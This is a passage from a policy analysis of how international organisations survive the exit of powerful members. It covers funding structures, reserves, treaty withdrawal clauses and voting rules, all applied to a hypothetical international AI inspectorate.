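The League was failing before most of these exits happened, although they look like an obvious cause of its collapse. It had not stopped Japan from seizing Manchuria in 1931, and Japan left after the League rejected its claims there. Italy left after the League condemned its invasion of Ethiopia. France and Britain, the two remaining permanent members of the League's Council, preferred to deal with Italy directly. Important governments had stopped bringing their disputes to the League.

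The League's secretariat did little to resist. Dijkstra and Debre recount that its secretary-general, Joseph Avenol, spent the day Germany annexed Austria in 1938 planting trees on the League's lawn. He resigned in 1940. Much of the staff scattered to places such as Princeton and Montreal, while his successor, Sean Lester, kept a small office open in Geneva because he wanted something to survive for after the war.

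After the Second World War, governments founded the United Nations instead of reviving the League. The Soviet Union was hostile to the League, which had expelled it, and the US Senate had refused to accept League membership after the First World War. Without these two countries, a revived League would have had the same weakness as the old one. League officials at first had no assigned seats at the 1945 San Francisco conference, where governments negotiated the UN Charter. About 200 League officials later went to work for the UN, which also took over the League's buildings and archives.

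The ILO came out of the same peace settlement as the League but outlived it. The United States joined in 1934. The ILO moved its headquarters to Montreal during the war and became a specialised agency of the UN in 1946. Governments still wanted an organisation to set labour standards, and the United States, which emerged from the war as the strongest country, was already a member.

The League of Nations stopped doing its main job, keeping the peace, years before it was legally dissolved. A researcher who went by the date of dissolution would have counted it as still existing in 1940, when German troops occupied Paris.

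### Sixty-six exits at once

On 7 January 2026 Donald Trump signed an order to take the United States out of 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN. The list included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate convention, UN Women, the International Renewable Energy Agency and much smaller bodies for cotton, tropical timber, and lead and zinc. Under the order, withdrawing from a UN body meant no longer taking part in it or funding it, as far as American law allowed.

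The historical survival rates may be a fair guide for the independent treaty organisations on this list, such as the International Renewable Energy Agency, but many of the 66 are bodies of other kinds. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out bodies created by other international organisations, which would exclude many of the UN bodies. She cites earlier research showing that such offshoots died at a higher rate than independent organisations between 1981 and 1992. The UN's new scientific panel on AI is also an offshoot, though the order did not cover it.

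It is too early to tell which of the 66 will survive. Members can dissolve an organisation quickly, but under the usual coding rules, one that becomes inactive counts as dead only after ten years. A body that last met in January 2026 would not be counted as dead until 2036.

Changes in the UN bodies will also be hard to attribute to the order. Several, including regional economic commissions, depend on the UN's regular budget, which was already short of money, so a commission that shrank in 2026 might have shrunk without the order.

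### A young body with powerful founders

A new AI organisation would start with most of the features associated with early death. It would lack a long record and might have few members and a small staff. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model that excludes successions and mergers, each additional member is associated with a risk of death about 4 per cent lower. If the relationship held, an organisation with 20 members would face nearly two and a half times the risk of one with 40. She warns that successful organisations also attract members, so recruiting 20 more states would not necessarily make an unsuccessful one safer.

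The subject of its work would also matter. In the same model, technical and scientific organisations have about half the hazard of economic ones, while security organisations have nearly twice as much. During the First World War and the decade after it, 2 of 19 technical organisations and both security organisations died. Governments could see a body that compared testing methods as technical, but they would probably see one that inspected data centres as a security organisation.

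The United States or China could be both a founder of an AI body and its strongest economy. The 2024 study tested founders and powerful members in separate models, so its results don't show what would happen if a member that was both left, and adding the two coefficients would be meaningless. UNESCO is one relevant case. It survived the exits of the United States, a founding member and its largest contributor, but it was almost 40 years old at the first exit.

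The United States eventually rejoined six of the 12 organisations it had left by 2011. The youngest, a council for research on the sea, was about 17 years old when the United States announced it was leaving. An AI body might have to face its first hostile government sooner, in its first decade.

Members returned between 5 years (the ILO) and 52 years (the sea council) after announcing their exit, with a median of 14 years. An AI inspectorate could not wait that long for a member to return, although a labour organisation can, because factories and trade unions will still be there.

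A count of deaths would also miss the organisations Gray calls zombies. About half of the international economic organisations she studied were functioning and nearly 38 per cent were zombies, so deaths made up only about a quarter of the failures. Her measurements cover 67 regional economic organisations, which is far too few for von Borzyskowski and Vabulas to test whether exits turn living organisations into zombies, so they leave that question to future research.

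The studies that count only deaths would class the hypothetical AI inspectorate as surviving, even after it had lost access to 42 of the 50 data centres it inspected.

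## Which ways of funding withstand the loss of the largest payer?

Money can't get inspectors back into data centres that a government has closed to them, but a body that still has access, or never needed it, can prepare to lose its largest payer. How hard that is depends first on how much the body costs.

### What an AI body costs

Curl's estimates run from about $5 million a year for assessing the science to $10 billion for joint research. The $5 million figure is probably too low for AI. The IPCC costs little because its scientists work unpaid and it publishes its main reports only every five to seven years. An AI panel would have to report more often, and Curl expects it would need to pay its experts.

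Some newer proposals for small expert bodies give a better idea of the cost. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) budgets about $12 million a year for a research institute of some 25 people, or $480,000 per person, including the building, visitors and conferences. *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) proposes employing 50 to 60 experts for three years and puts the cost in the "tens of millions". At Wallsten's cost per person, the total would be $72 million to $86 million. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) calls for about $50 million over two to three years to watch for AI systems operating outside human control, mostly through public data. An expert body without inspection powers might therefore cost $12 million to $30 million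 a year.

Parts of Curl's October 2024 comparison are out of date. He used the British and American safety institutes to show what national bodies spend, but the American one now has a different mission. The first International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel have since filled part of the gap whose cost he estimated. His figures for standards and enforcement are less dated because they are based on the budgets of much older agencies.

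The research estimate is the least certain. Technology firms have greatly increased their spending on data centres since Curl wrote. Wallsten cites a plan for a "CERN for AI" with €35 billion and 3,000 staff. That budget would fall well within Curl's range if spread over ten years, but would exceed it if spread over three.

A modest laboratory could also cost less than Curl's $1 billion minimum. His own examples include a planned American research facility at $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, and the Allen Institute for AI, which spends $30 million a year on computing. A laboratory that only tested and adapted existing models might run on similar sums, if the companies shared them.

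### Gifts can stop, and so can dues

Curl offers five principles for funding an AI body:

- Dues should reflect what each member gets out of the body.
- The body should be flexible with members that can't pay, but able to penalise non-payment.
- Its core work should survive the loss of all voluntary contributions.
- Formal rules should govern earmarked gifts.
- It should earn some money of its own.

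The WHO could not survive without voluntary contributions. In Health Policy Watch's *WHO Budget Replenishment Text Keeps Door Open to ‘Earmarked’ Donations*, the campaigner Lauren Paremoer points out that they were to provide $5.69 billion of the WHO's $6.83 billion budget for 2024 and 2025. Without that 83 per cent, the WHO would have had $1.15 billion for two years. The International Organization for Migration relied on voluntary contributions for 95 per cent of its 2024 budget.

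Health Policy Watch's *WHO Needs to Explore Incentives for Flexible Donations* summarises a paper in the medical journal BMJ that puts the voluntary share of the WHO's funding at 88 per cent. The paper suggests that rewarding donors for flexible gifts might work better than periodically asking members for higher dues. Flexible gifts would let the WHO move money to wherever it was short. But a donor can stop a flexible gift as suddenly as an earmarked one, so this approach wouldn't help much if the largest donor left.

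Dues are not safe either, as the UN's shortage of cash shows. A body funded entirely by dues would pass Curl's test but could still lose 22 per cent of its income in a year. A body's founders should therefore ask whether its core work would survive losing both all gifts and the largest member's dues.

After losing 22 per cent of its budget, the hypothetical AI inspectorate could still inspect each data centre once a year, but not twice. Whether it could still do its core work therefore depends on how many yearly inspections that work requires.

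### When a $100 million body loses its largest payer

The table shows how much more the remaining members of a body with a $100 million budget would have to pay to replace the lost money in full. The 22 and 20 per cent shares are what the United States and China owe to the UN's regular budget, and the 60 per cent share is explained below.

| Who stops paying | Money left | Rise in the other members' dues |
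|---|---|---|
| One member with a 22% share | $78 million | 28% |
| One member under a 10% cap | $90 million | 11% |
| Two members, with 22% and 20% | $58 million | 72% |
| Two members, each under a 10% cap | $80 million | 25% |
| One member with a 60% share | $40 million | 150% |

A 10 per cent cap moves $12 million of the largest payer's bill to the other members from the first year. A member that paid $5 million when the largest payer's share was 22 per cent would pay about $5.8 million with the cap. If the largest payer then left, that member would pay $6.4 million with or without the cap. Under the cap, the other members therefore pay just over half of the increase every year, even if the largest payer never leaves.

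This may still be a good bargain. Parliaments can find an extra 11 per cent at short notice more easily than an extra 28 per cent, and a member that withholds $10 million has less leverage than one that withholds $22 million. But poorer countries would be subsidising the richest one, and the body needs at least ten members that can each pay a substantial share.

Dues based on use, such as shipping tonnage or trade, can make the problem much worse. Curl likes them because the members that benefit most pay most. For joint research, he suggests basing dues on how many researchers come from each member. Italians make up 16.1 per cent of CERN's personnel and Germans 9.3 per cent, so Italy would pay more than Germany despite having a smaller economy. He says this would need a cap on dues and hiring on merit to stop members from gaming the system.

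An inspectorate that charged by use would bill each state according to its number of data centres. In the invented example, state A hosts 30 of the 50 centres, so it would owe 60 per cent of the budget, and its departure would raise everyone else's dues by 150 per cent. State A would also have a reason to under-report its centres. The more fundamental problem is that A would pay the most for inspections that mainly benefit other countries. Charging by use therefore suits a shared laboratory much better than an inspectorate.

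### How many months a reserve buys

A reserve lets a body keep working while its members argue about who will pay. The table shows how many months different reserves would last for the same $100 million body.

| Reserve | One capped member stops ($10 million a year) | Largest payer stops ($22 million) | Two largest stop ($42 million) | All income stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 30 | 14 | 7 | 3 |
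| $50 million | 60 | 27 | 14 | 6 |
| $100 million | 120 | 55 | 29 | 12 |

An institution would need a reserve of $88 million to outlast one hostile four-year American presidency, and $308 million to last 14 years, the median time before the United States rejoined an organisation. A more ordinary reserve gives members time to agree on a new scale of dues, but probably not enough to wait for the United States to return.

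Building a reserve out of normal income is slow. Wallsten sets aside $800,000 of his $12 million annual budget for contingencies and reserves. At that rate, a body with a budget of $100 million would set aside $6.7 million a year and take seven and a half years to build a reserve of $50 million, provided it never had to draw on the money. If it opened in 2027, it would face a new US president long before then. The founders would do better to fund the reserve at the start and exempt it from any rule that returns unspent money to members.

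All these figures assume that the members are free to share out the missing dues. If the largest payer remains a member but withholds its dues, it still owes them, and the others may refuse to cover the gap. The founders could agree in advance that after a year of non-payment the body may bill the other members for the missing amount and refund them if the debtor pays. That would protect the body's work but soften the consequences for the debtor, since the others would be paying its bill.

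### What patience with Greece cost CERN

Greece had trouble paying for its membership of CERN well before its debt crisis. The CERN Council's *Resolution on the Greek Contribution* (1993) kept Greece's contribution at 40 per cent of its full dues for 1994 and noted an understanding that Greece would clear its debts within 18 months.

The problem came back with the crisis. By early 2012, the Greek official in charge of research was €10 million short and had to choose between paying the €17 million CERN subscription and making further cuts to 11 national research centres, according to Physics Today's *Austerity may force Greece to reduce CERN funds* (2012). One idea was for CERN to pay half the subscription that year and Greece to repay it in 2013 or 2014. Curl notes that the temporary suspension of its dues let Greece keep funding research at home without losing its membership.

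CERN gave Greece more time to pay its debt rather than forgiving it. Greece owed 33.9 million Swiss francs by 2016, according to Foudas (2023), the country's scientific delegate, in the presentation *Introduction to the Greek Participation at CERN*. The CERN Council's *Hundred and Eighty-First Session of Council* (2016) records a resolution that let Greece repay its arrears over 15 years and cut its normal dues by 15 per cent from 2017 to 2019. Greece must make up that reduction later, so its last instalment is due in December 2034. Foudas reports that it has paid on time since 2016.

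By being patient with Greece, CERN kept a member and seems likely to get its money, and Greek physicists kept their place in the experiments. But Greece pays only about 1 per cent of CERN's budget. Its debt in 2016 was about 2.7 years of full dues, or roughly 3 per cent of what CERN spends in a year. If a member with a 22 per cent share fell equally far behind, it would owe about 60 per cent of a year's budget. For the $100 million body, that is $59 million, more than a $50 million reserve could cover.

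Austria's experience at CERN also shows that even modest dues can be at risk. In May 2009 its science minister announced that the country would leave CERN to save a yearly fee of €20 million. The fee was small for the Austrian state but took up 70 per cent of the money available for international institutes, according to *Austria to pull out of European CERN institute* (2009). Austria stayed in the end. For an AI body, it may matter a good deal which ministry pays the dues. A science ministry might have to cancel grants to find $5 million, an amount that would be a negligible part of a defence ministry's budget.

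### Money with conditions, and money for services

Daugirdas (2021), in *Funding Global Governance*, argues that heavy reliance on earmarked gifts can weaken members' joint control of an organisation. She sees particular risks in using such gifts to fund setting standards and judging whether members have behaved properly, and an AI inspectorate would do both.

Curl reports proposals for an organisation to require a minimum number of donors for each project, cap the share of a programme's budget that any one donor can provide, and decide beforehand which conditions it will accept. For example, it could let a donor restrict its money to vaccines, but not to vaccines made in the donor's own country.

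The cap would also limit the damage when a donor leaves. If no donor may give more than a quarter of the budget of a $10 million programme for testing AI models, the programme needs at least four donors and can lose at most $2.5 million when one leaves. But if it has exactly four, one departure puts it below the minimum and could force it to close. The body should apply the minimum when it accepts a project and then allow about a year to replace a donor that leaves.

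Rules like these sometimes require an organisation to refuse money, which is hard if it depends on donations. Most of the WHO's voluntary funding is earmarked, according to *Financing the World Health Organization*. An organisation that pays its salaries from dues can afford to turn down a badly designed donation, so rules on earmarking depend on a secure core budget.

Fees for services can help an institution withstand the loss of its largest payer. The International Telecommunication Union planned to cover 20.9 per cent of its 2024 budget by charging for services such as publications and radio filings, and the International Organization for Standardization got nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on sales of its standards. An AI body could charge governments for training their inspectors, or for testing a model before a ministry buys it. Charging AI companies, however, would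 make the body depend on the firms it examines.

Service fees don't always spread the risk. Suppose a body with a $100 million budget raises $20 million from fees that governments pay for services and $80 million from dues. A member that pays 22 per cent of the dues contributes $17.6 million. If it also buys half the services, it pays another $10 million in fees, and the body would lose $27.6 million if it left. If dues funded the whole budget, the body would lose only $22 million.

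### Pledges and the bonds that vaccines paid for

Governments can promise money for several years at once, as China did for the WHO. This helps with planning, but in many countries the legislature still has to approve each instalment, so a new government can usually break the promise at the next budget.

Donor governments to the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), which started in 2006, signed legally binding pledges to make payments for as long as 20 years. IFFIm sold bonds backed by those pledges, passed the money to Gavi, the vaccine partnership, and uses the governments' payments to repay investors. Gavi could therefore buy vaccines years before the donors had paid for them.

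Suppose ten governments each pledge $5 million a year for ten years to an AI body. Investors who want 4 per cent interest would lend about $405 million against the $500 million of pledges. If one government stopped paying in the third year, the investors would bear the shortfall because the AI body would already have its money. A government might also be more reluctant to break a promise to bondholders than to fall behind on payments to an international organisation.

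The protection has limits. If the body spends the $405 million in four years, it has no income from those pledges for the next six. Bonds are therefore a sensible way to buy computers for a joint laboratory but a poor way to pay inspectors' salaries. They also work only for governments that are willing to bind their successors. Britain, France and Italy were among IFFIm's original donors, but the United States was not.

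### Who pays for the first three years?

Harris and Deb think philanthropists should start an AI body without waiting for governments. One or more donors would fund an interim institution for three years. It would help countries write compatible AI laws, work on common technical standards and plan its own succession, and by the end of that time it could pass to the UN. Deb works for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, so he is recommending a role for his own field. But the argument for speed is reasonable, because a private donor can act even if rival governments are each waiting for the others to commit first.

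The precedents are less encouraging than Harris and Deb suggest. In 1997 Ted Turner announced a gift of $1 billion, originally meant to "erase the debt" that the United States owed to the UN. The money instead went through a new foundation to UN projects, and the American debt remained. He gave a smaller sum in 2000 to cover a gap in American dues, but that was an exception. Harris and Deb's other example is the Gates Foundation, which gave the WHO $531 million in 2018 and 2019, when the United States gave $893 million. So a foundation can pay on the scale of a major state, but the organisation may then have another very large payer that it could lose.

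Bollinger and colleagues also want their monitoring body to be funded mainly by philanthropy, but they acknowledge the drawbacks. Foundations answer to no electorate. Their priorities change, and they can withdraw funding faster than a government loses office. Most of the money for AI safety comes from the United States, with Britain second, so a body that relied on it might adopt those countries' concerns. AI companies could also route money through intermediary foundations that look independent.

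Their remedy is to limit the share of funding from any one funder or region, and to add money that governments give jointly. The limit is sensible but would delay the start. With a 10 per cent limit, a $50 million budget needs ten donors giving $5 million each, whereas Harris and Deb's plan could begin with a single gift. A body could start with one large donor and phase in the limit over its first three years.

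The harder problem comes in the fourth year, when governments would have to take over the funding. At $25 million a year, 40 governments would need to pay an average of $625,000 each, which most of them could afford. But none of them has promised to, and the UN, which Harris and Deb had in mind as the new owner, has since cut about a fifth of its posts for lack of cash. Donors could make the final year's grant conditional on signed commitments from governments, so that the experts don't spend that year looking for new jobs.

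### Endowments

An endowment is a sum that an institution invests to fund its work. If the body with the $100 million annual budget spent 4 per cent of its endowment each year, it would need $2.5 billion at the start. Split equally among 40 members, that would be $62.5 million each, or 25 years' average dues, paid before the body began work.

Philanthropists would struggle to provide $2.5 billion. Harris and Deb estimate that private American foundations gave, as a rough minimum, more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. By that estimate, $2.5 billion is about 25 times what these foundations spent on AI governance and policy in those six years.

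A small institute is a more realistic candidate for an endowment. Wallsten thinks that $250 million could fund his institute in perpetuity, at $12 million a year, or 4.8 per cent of the endowment. At a more cautious 4 per cent, it would need $300 million. He wants donors to have no board seats, no vetoes and no right to take money back. He hopes that AI companies will pay for much of the endowment.

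An endowment can shrink even if donors cannot withdraw their money. If markets fell by a fifth, the $2.5 billion would become $2 billion, and 4 per cent of it would be $80 million instead of $100 million. The body would lose the same share of its income as if a member contributing 20 per cent had left, though markets may recover sooner than a government changes its mind.

An irrevocable gift can also run out. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, and added $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back, but if the trust spends its capital, the board will eventually need another gift, which Meta could decline to make.

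Money does not guarantee survival either. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024 although, according to Wallsten, the funding had not disappeared. The university had frozen the institute's fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew staff contracts. Wallsten blames a poor fit with the university's rules, while some other accounts also mention controversies over the director.

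The table sums up who can cut off each source of money.

| Source | Who can cut it off | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Dues based on income or use | A member's government or legislature | At the next payment date |
| Multi-year pledges | The pledging government or its legislature | Usually at the next instalment |
| Bonds against pledges | Nobody, once investors have paid | New borrowing can stop at once |
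| Reserve | The members, if they vote to return it | At the next budget |
| Fees for services to states | Each customer | When its contract ends |
| Foundation grants | The foundation's trustees | Usually when the grant ends |
| Irrevocable endowment | Nobody, though markets can shrink it | Within months in a crash |

### Should anyone be able to cut off the money?

The funding sources that are hardest to cut off also give members the least control. Governments that think an organisation is wasteful or biased often have no better way to press for change than withholding money. American withholding in the 1980s helped bring about a cut in UN staff that several other large contributors also wanted. If an endowment had funded the UN, those governments would have had to persuade a majority of members, most of which paid very little.

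Wallsten partly recognises this problem. He writes that if his institute has not informed a single policy decision after five years, its founders should revise or abandon the design, and he wants outside reviewers to judge it. But reviewers can't withdraw an irrevocable endowment, and the trustees who could close the institute would have little reason to. He complains that established government agencies are nearly impossible to shut down, but an endowed institute would have the same fault, and no legislature would question it each year. He also accepts that founders have the most influence when they create an institute, so donors who give up control later may already have chosen the first board and its mandate.

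A partial endowment would avoid the worst of this. The $100 million body would need an endowment of $550 million to replace only the largest payer's $22 million. That payer could then leave without causing a crisis, and the members together would keep control by voting on the other $78 million every year. If the body failed, they could shrink it to about a fifth of its size.

How much independence is acceptable depends on what the body does. If a research institute that nobody can close turns out to be useless, it wastes $12 million a year. An inspectorate, however, would have the right to enter data centres and examine models worth billions of dollars, and few governments would give that right to a body whose funding they could never cut.

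## What can treaty rules on exit, voting and entry into force achieve?

Governments that let inspectors into their data centres will want a way to end the arrangement other than cutting off funding. The founding treaty has to settle how a member may leave, how many votes a decision needs and which states must join before the treaty takes effect. These rules determine how much warning the other members get when a government turns against the body, and whether they can carry on without that government's consent, but they cannot make a government value the body's work.

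### Leaving a treaty that has no exit clause

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets default rules for treaties that don't include their own. Under Article 54, a state may leave in whatever way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties agree. Under Article 56, a state can leave a treaty that doesn't mention exit only if the parties meant to allow it or the "nature of the treaty" implies a right to leave, and it must give 12 months' notice.

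The phrase about the treaty's nature was a compromise. Helfer (2012) recounts in *Terminating Treaties* how Humphrey Waldock, who prepared an early draft for the UN, tried to list the treaties that states could leave even without an exit clause. He included the founding treaties of international organisations but put disarmament treaties on a separate list of those that continue indefinitely. His colleagues could not agree on the lists. A treaty that set up an AI inspectorate would arguably belong on both, so a state that wanted to leave and the members that wanted it to stay would each have a respectable legal argument.

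States have left organisations whose treaties had no exit clause. The Soviet Union and eight allies left the WHO in its early years, and Indonesia left the UN in 1965. They later returned, accepted that they had only paused their participation, and paid part of the dues for the years they had missed. North Korea had less success when it tried to leave a UN human rights treaty in 1997. The UN Secretary-General replied that withdrawal required the consent of every other party, and in 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report under the treaty.

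Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining duties. A state that tried to leave in 2032 because AI had become far more powerful would struggle to call the change unforeseen, since that prospect is the reason for negotiating the treaty.

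### Notice periods, reasons and fixed terms

Most negotiators write their own exit rules. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) found that 70 per cent of treaties in a random sample had a withdrawal clause, and only 13 agreements had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no fixed term. Exit clauses are less common in security treaties. Helfer reports that *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010) found no exit clause in more than half of the security agreements in its sample.

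The usual withdrawal clause requires six or 12 months' notice and no explanation. During that time the departing state keeps all its duties and can change its mind. Arms control treaties often also require the state to name "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests, but the state judges for itself whether such events have happened. When George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause like this, he needed only to cite the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states.

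Other treaties expire on a set date unless the members renew them. Koremenos reports in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book, that the typical agreement has a fixed term, as do more than 80 per cent of economic ones. Her earlier paper *Contracting around International Uncertainty* found that states use fixed terms more where the future is harder to predict, so they would suit AI. Fixed terms also seem to speed up negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that states took twice as long to negotiate agreements without a fixed term as short-term ones.

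A fixed term also lets a treaty lapse without anyone having to leave it. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, was due to expire in February 2021. The two governments extended it two days before the deadline, and only because Joe Biden had become president two weeks earlier. It has since expired. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also had a fixed term, of 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

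Leaving a treaty does not cancel obligations that arose before the exit. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention preserves them, and some founding treaties say the same about unpaid dues. Organizations still have to wait for the money they are owed, as UNESCO did after the United States left in 2018. Investment treaties go further and often protect existing investments for another 10 to 20 years after a state withdraws. An AI treaty could similarly preserve a right to inspect models that a state's developers had trained while it was a member. But inspectors who were refused access would not have the remedy that investors have, which is to take the state to arbitration and pursue its assets abroad.

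### Does a hard exit keep states out?

An easy exit should attract members, because a government that can leave risks less by joining. It also weakens each member's promise to the others. If leaving is hard, cautious governments may never join, and governments that do join may break the rules instead. When Russia wanted to stop cooperating under New START in 2023, it announced that it was suspending its participation, which the treaty did not provide for, rather than withdrawing under the exit clause.

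The evidence suggests that states mind a long notice period less than this reasoning implies. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were *more* likely to sign those with relatively long notice. A long notice period restrains the state that signs, but it also reassures it that the others can't suddenly leave. Koremenos and Nau examined the clauses of 86 agreements and, as Peacock and colleagues summarise it, found longer notice periods where members had more reason to cheat. (The 86 are probably the agreements in their sample of 142 that had an exit clause.)

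Neither result shows that a leading AI state would accept a long notice period. Few of the environmental agreements had one, and signing an agreement is easier than complying with it. Peacock and colleagues also found that states prefer clauses like those they have signed before, so some signatures may reflect the habits of government lawyers. A longer notice period would not necessarily help an institution survive either, since Debre and Dijkstra found no clear link between flexible clauses and survival.

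### Escape clauses and what they should cost

An escape clause lets a member temporarily suspend a duty without breaking or leaving the treaty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, built a mathematical model to explain why almost all trade agreements have one. In the model, two governments agree to keep trade barriers low. Each knows that it may one day face great pressure from a struggling industry to raise them, but doesn't know when. Without an escape clause, a government under enough pressure breaks the agreement, and cooperation ends. With one, it raises its barriers temporarily, pays a penalty and then resumes cooperation. The other government tolerates this because it may need the clause itself.

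The penalty has to be moderate. Suppose future cooperation under an AI treaty is worth 25 to a government. Shutting out inspectors is worth 4 in an ordinary year and 30 in a bad year, when its army or developers demand secrecy. If the government leaves, it gets that year's gain but loses the 25.

| Penalty for suspending | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Suspends (27, against 25 for complying) | Suspends (53) |
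| 10 | Complies (25, against 19 for suspending) | Suspends, then returns (45, against 30 for leaving) |
| 40 | Complies (25) | Leaves (30, against 15 for suspending) |

With these figures, any penalty between 4 and 25 keeps the government in the treaty and limits suspensions to bad years. The trade record fits the idea that the size of the penalty matters. From 1950 to 1994, governments used the main escape clause of the world trade agreement only 150 times, because using it entitled injured exporters to compensation or retaliation. They used the anti-dumping rules, which carried lower penalties, more than 2,000 times from 1970 on. In the 1990s, they reduced the penalty for using the escape clause by ruling out retaliation for the first three years.

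Members of the whaling commission can exempt themselves from a decision without penalty by formally objecting to it. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium, so the ban never bound it. It still hunts whales commercially and is still a member.

An escape clause might have helped the invented inspectorate, whose state A closed its data centres to inspectors for a security review that it never finished. The treaty could have allowed closures of up to six months, with a penalty for any closure. In trade, the partners impose the penalty by raising barriers of their own, but most members of the inspectorate would have no frontier developers and nothing equivalent to withhold. The inspectorate could instead ask each member for a deposit on joining, which the member would forfeit if it suspended inspections.

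Rosendorff and Milner note that most arms control treaties lack escape clauses, and suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in that field. That seems unlikely to hold for AI, where rich companies have a great deal at stake. A better reason to be cautious about escape clauses in AI treaties is that six months without inspectors might be enough to train a dangerous model, whereas exporters can recover from six months of tariffs.

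### Why four months?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveys eight treaty regimes on weapons, warships and the environment. None set a test for when the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Their rules mostly dealt with a single member that wanted to leave early. The survey contains some errors, such as giving the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months instead of three, but they don't affect this finding.

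Finke then designed an exit for an imagined treaty that limits how much computing power a developer may use to train an AI system. He assumes that China and NATO members sign it and some weaker AI states stay outside. The treaty would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

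This means negotiators don't have to define safe AI before anyone knows how. But a government that dislikes the limit could reject every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to expire. If the treaty started in 2027, the five years would end in 2032, another American election year. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of signatories could be enough, but this would help only if the group did not include the unwilling state.

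He would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the treaty that has acquired enough chips to match the leading signatories and is starting to build a data centre to house the chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory with a longer notice period might still be bound by the limit when its rival's data centre was ready. Roughly seven in ten of the notice periods that Koremenos and Nau collected are longer than four months. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires 12 months' notice.

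The speed of AI progress supports Finke's concern. Researchers often measure it by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In 2026 Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both estimated that this time doubles about every four months. The table applies that rate to different notice periods and shows how each would affect the inspectorate if state A, which has 30 data centres and pays $22 million a year in dues, decided to leave.

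| Notice | Growth in task length | Remaining visits to A's centres | Dues A still owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 20 | $7 million |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 30 | $11 million |
| 12 months | 8 times | 60 | $22 million |
| 24 months | 64 times | 120 | $44 million |

On this trend, the length of task that AI systems can complete would double three times during a year's notice, from a day's work to eight days'. A year is a long time for a state to obey a limit that a rival ignores. The trend may not hold, though, and a limit on computing power would probably slow it for everyone who obeyed. Finke's figure also assumes that the signatories spot the new data centre on the first day of construction. He says he would recommend leaving out a withdrawal clause if every state able to build frontier AI had signed.

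The shorter notice period would hurt the members that remain. With four months' notice and visits at the normal pace, inspectors would not make a final visit to 10 of A's 30 centres. The other members would have to find $22 million a year before many of their parliaments had voted on the next budget. They would also have less time to bargain. At the Universal Postal Union, members met the American demand 11 months into a one-year notice period. Under Finke's rule, the United States would by then have been gone for seven months.

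A treaty could release a withdrawing government from the limit on training after four months but require it to pay dues and admit inspectors for a year. This would make the dues easier to claim. A government that had decided to race would be less likely to keep admitting inspectors for the eight months after the training limit ended.

### Who can stop a decision?

A member that stays can do more harm than one that leaves if the voting rules let it block the body's work. The table shows who could block a proposal in a 40-member body where member A pays 22 per cent of the dues and member B pays 20 per cent.

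| Voting rule | A alone | A and B together | One small member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One vote each, simple majority | No | No | No |
| One vote each, three-quarters majority | No | No | No |
| Votes in proportion to dues, two-thirds majority | No | Yes | No |
| Votes in proportion to dues, 80 per cent majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Koremenos argues in *(Re)discovering the continent* that powerful states will want special procedural rights before they pay more than their share. At the International Monetary Fund, for example, the biggest decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block them with its roughly 16.5 per cent. An AI body might have to offer a similar veto to attract a leading AI state, but it could exclude routine work from it.

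*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* provides for challenge inspections, in which officials visit a site where they suspect violations. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council would first have to approve the visit by consensus, so any state on the council could block an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft took as its model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it. This rule has had little testing, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

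A single remaining veto can stop an institution from working, even if its other voting rules are good. Members of the World Trade Organization adopt rulings in trade disputes unless all of them object, so the losing state can't block a ruling. But they appoint appeal judges by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear appeals. Founders of an AI body would need to set a fallback for every decision it can't work without, including the budget and the choice of director, in case members fail to agree. For example, the previous year's budget could continue, and a deputy could take over as director.

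Majority voting stops an unwilling state from blocking decisions, but the state can still leave, as Japan did after other members of the whaling commission outvoted it. The founders could therefore let a majority decide on schedules, staff and testing methods, and set higher voting thresholds for duties that members did not accept when they joined.

### Starting before everyone has joined

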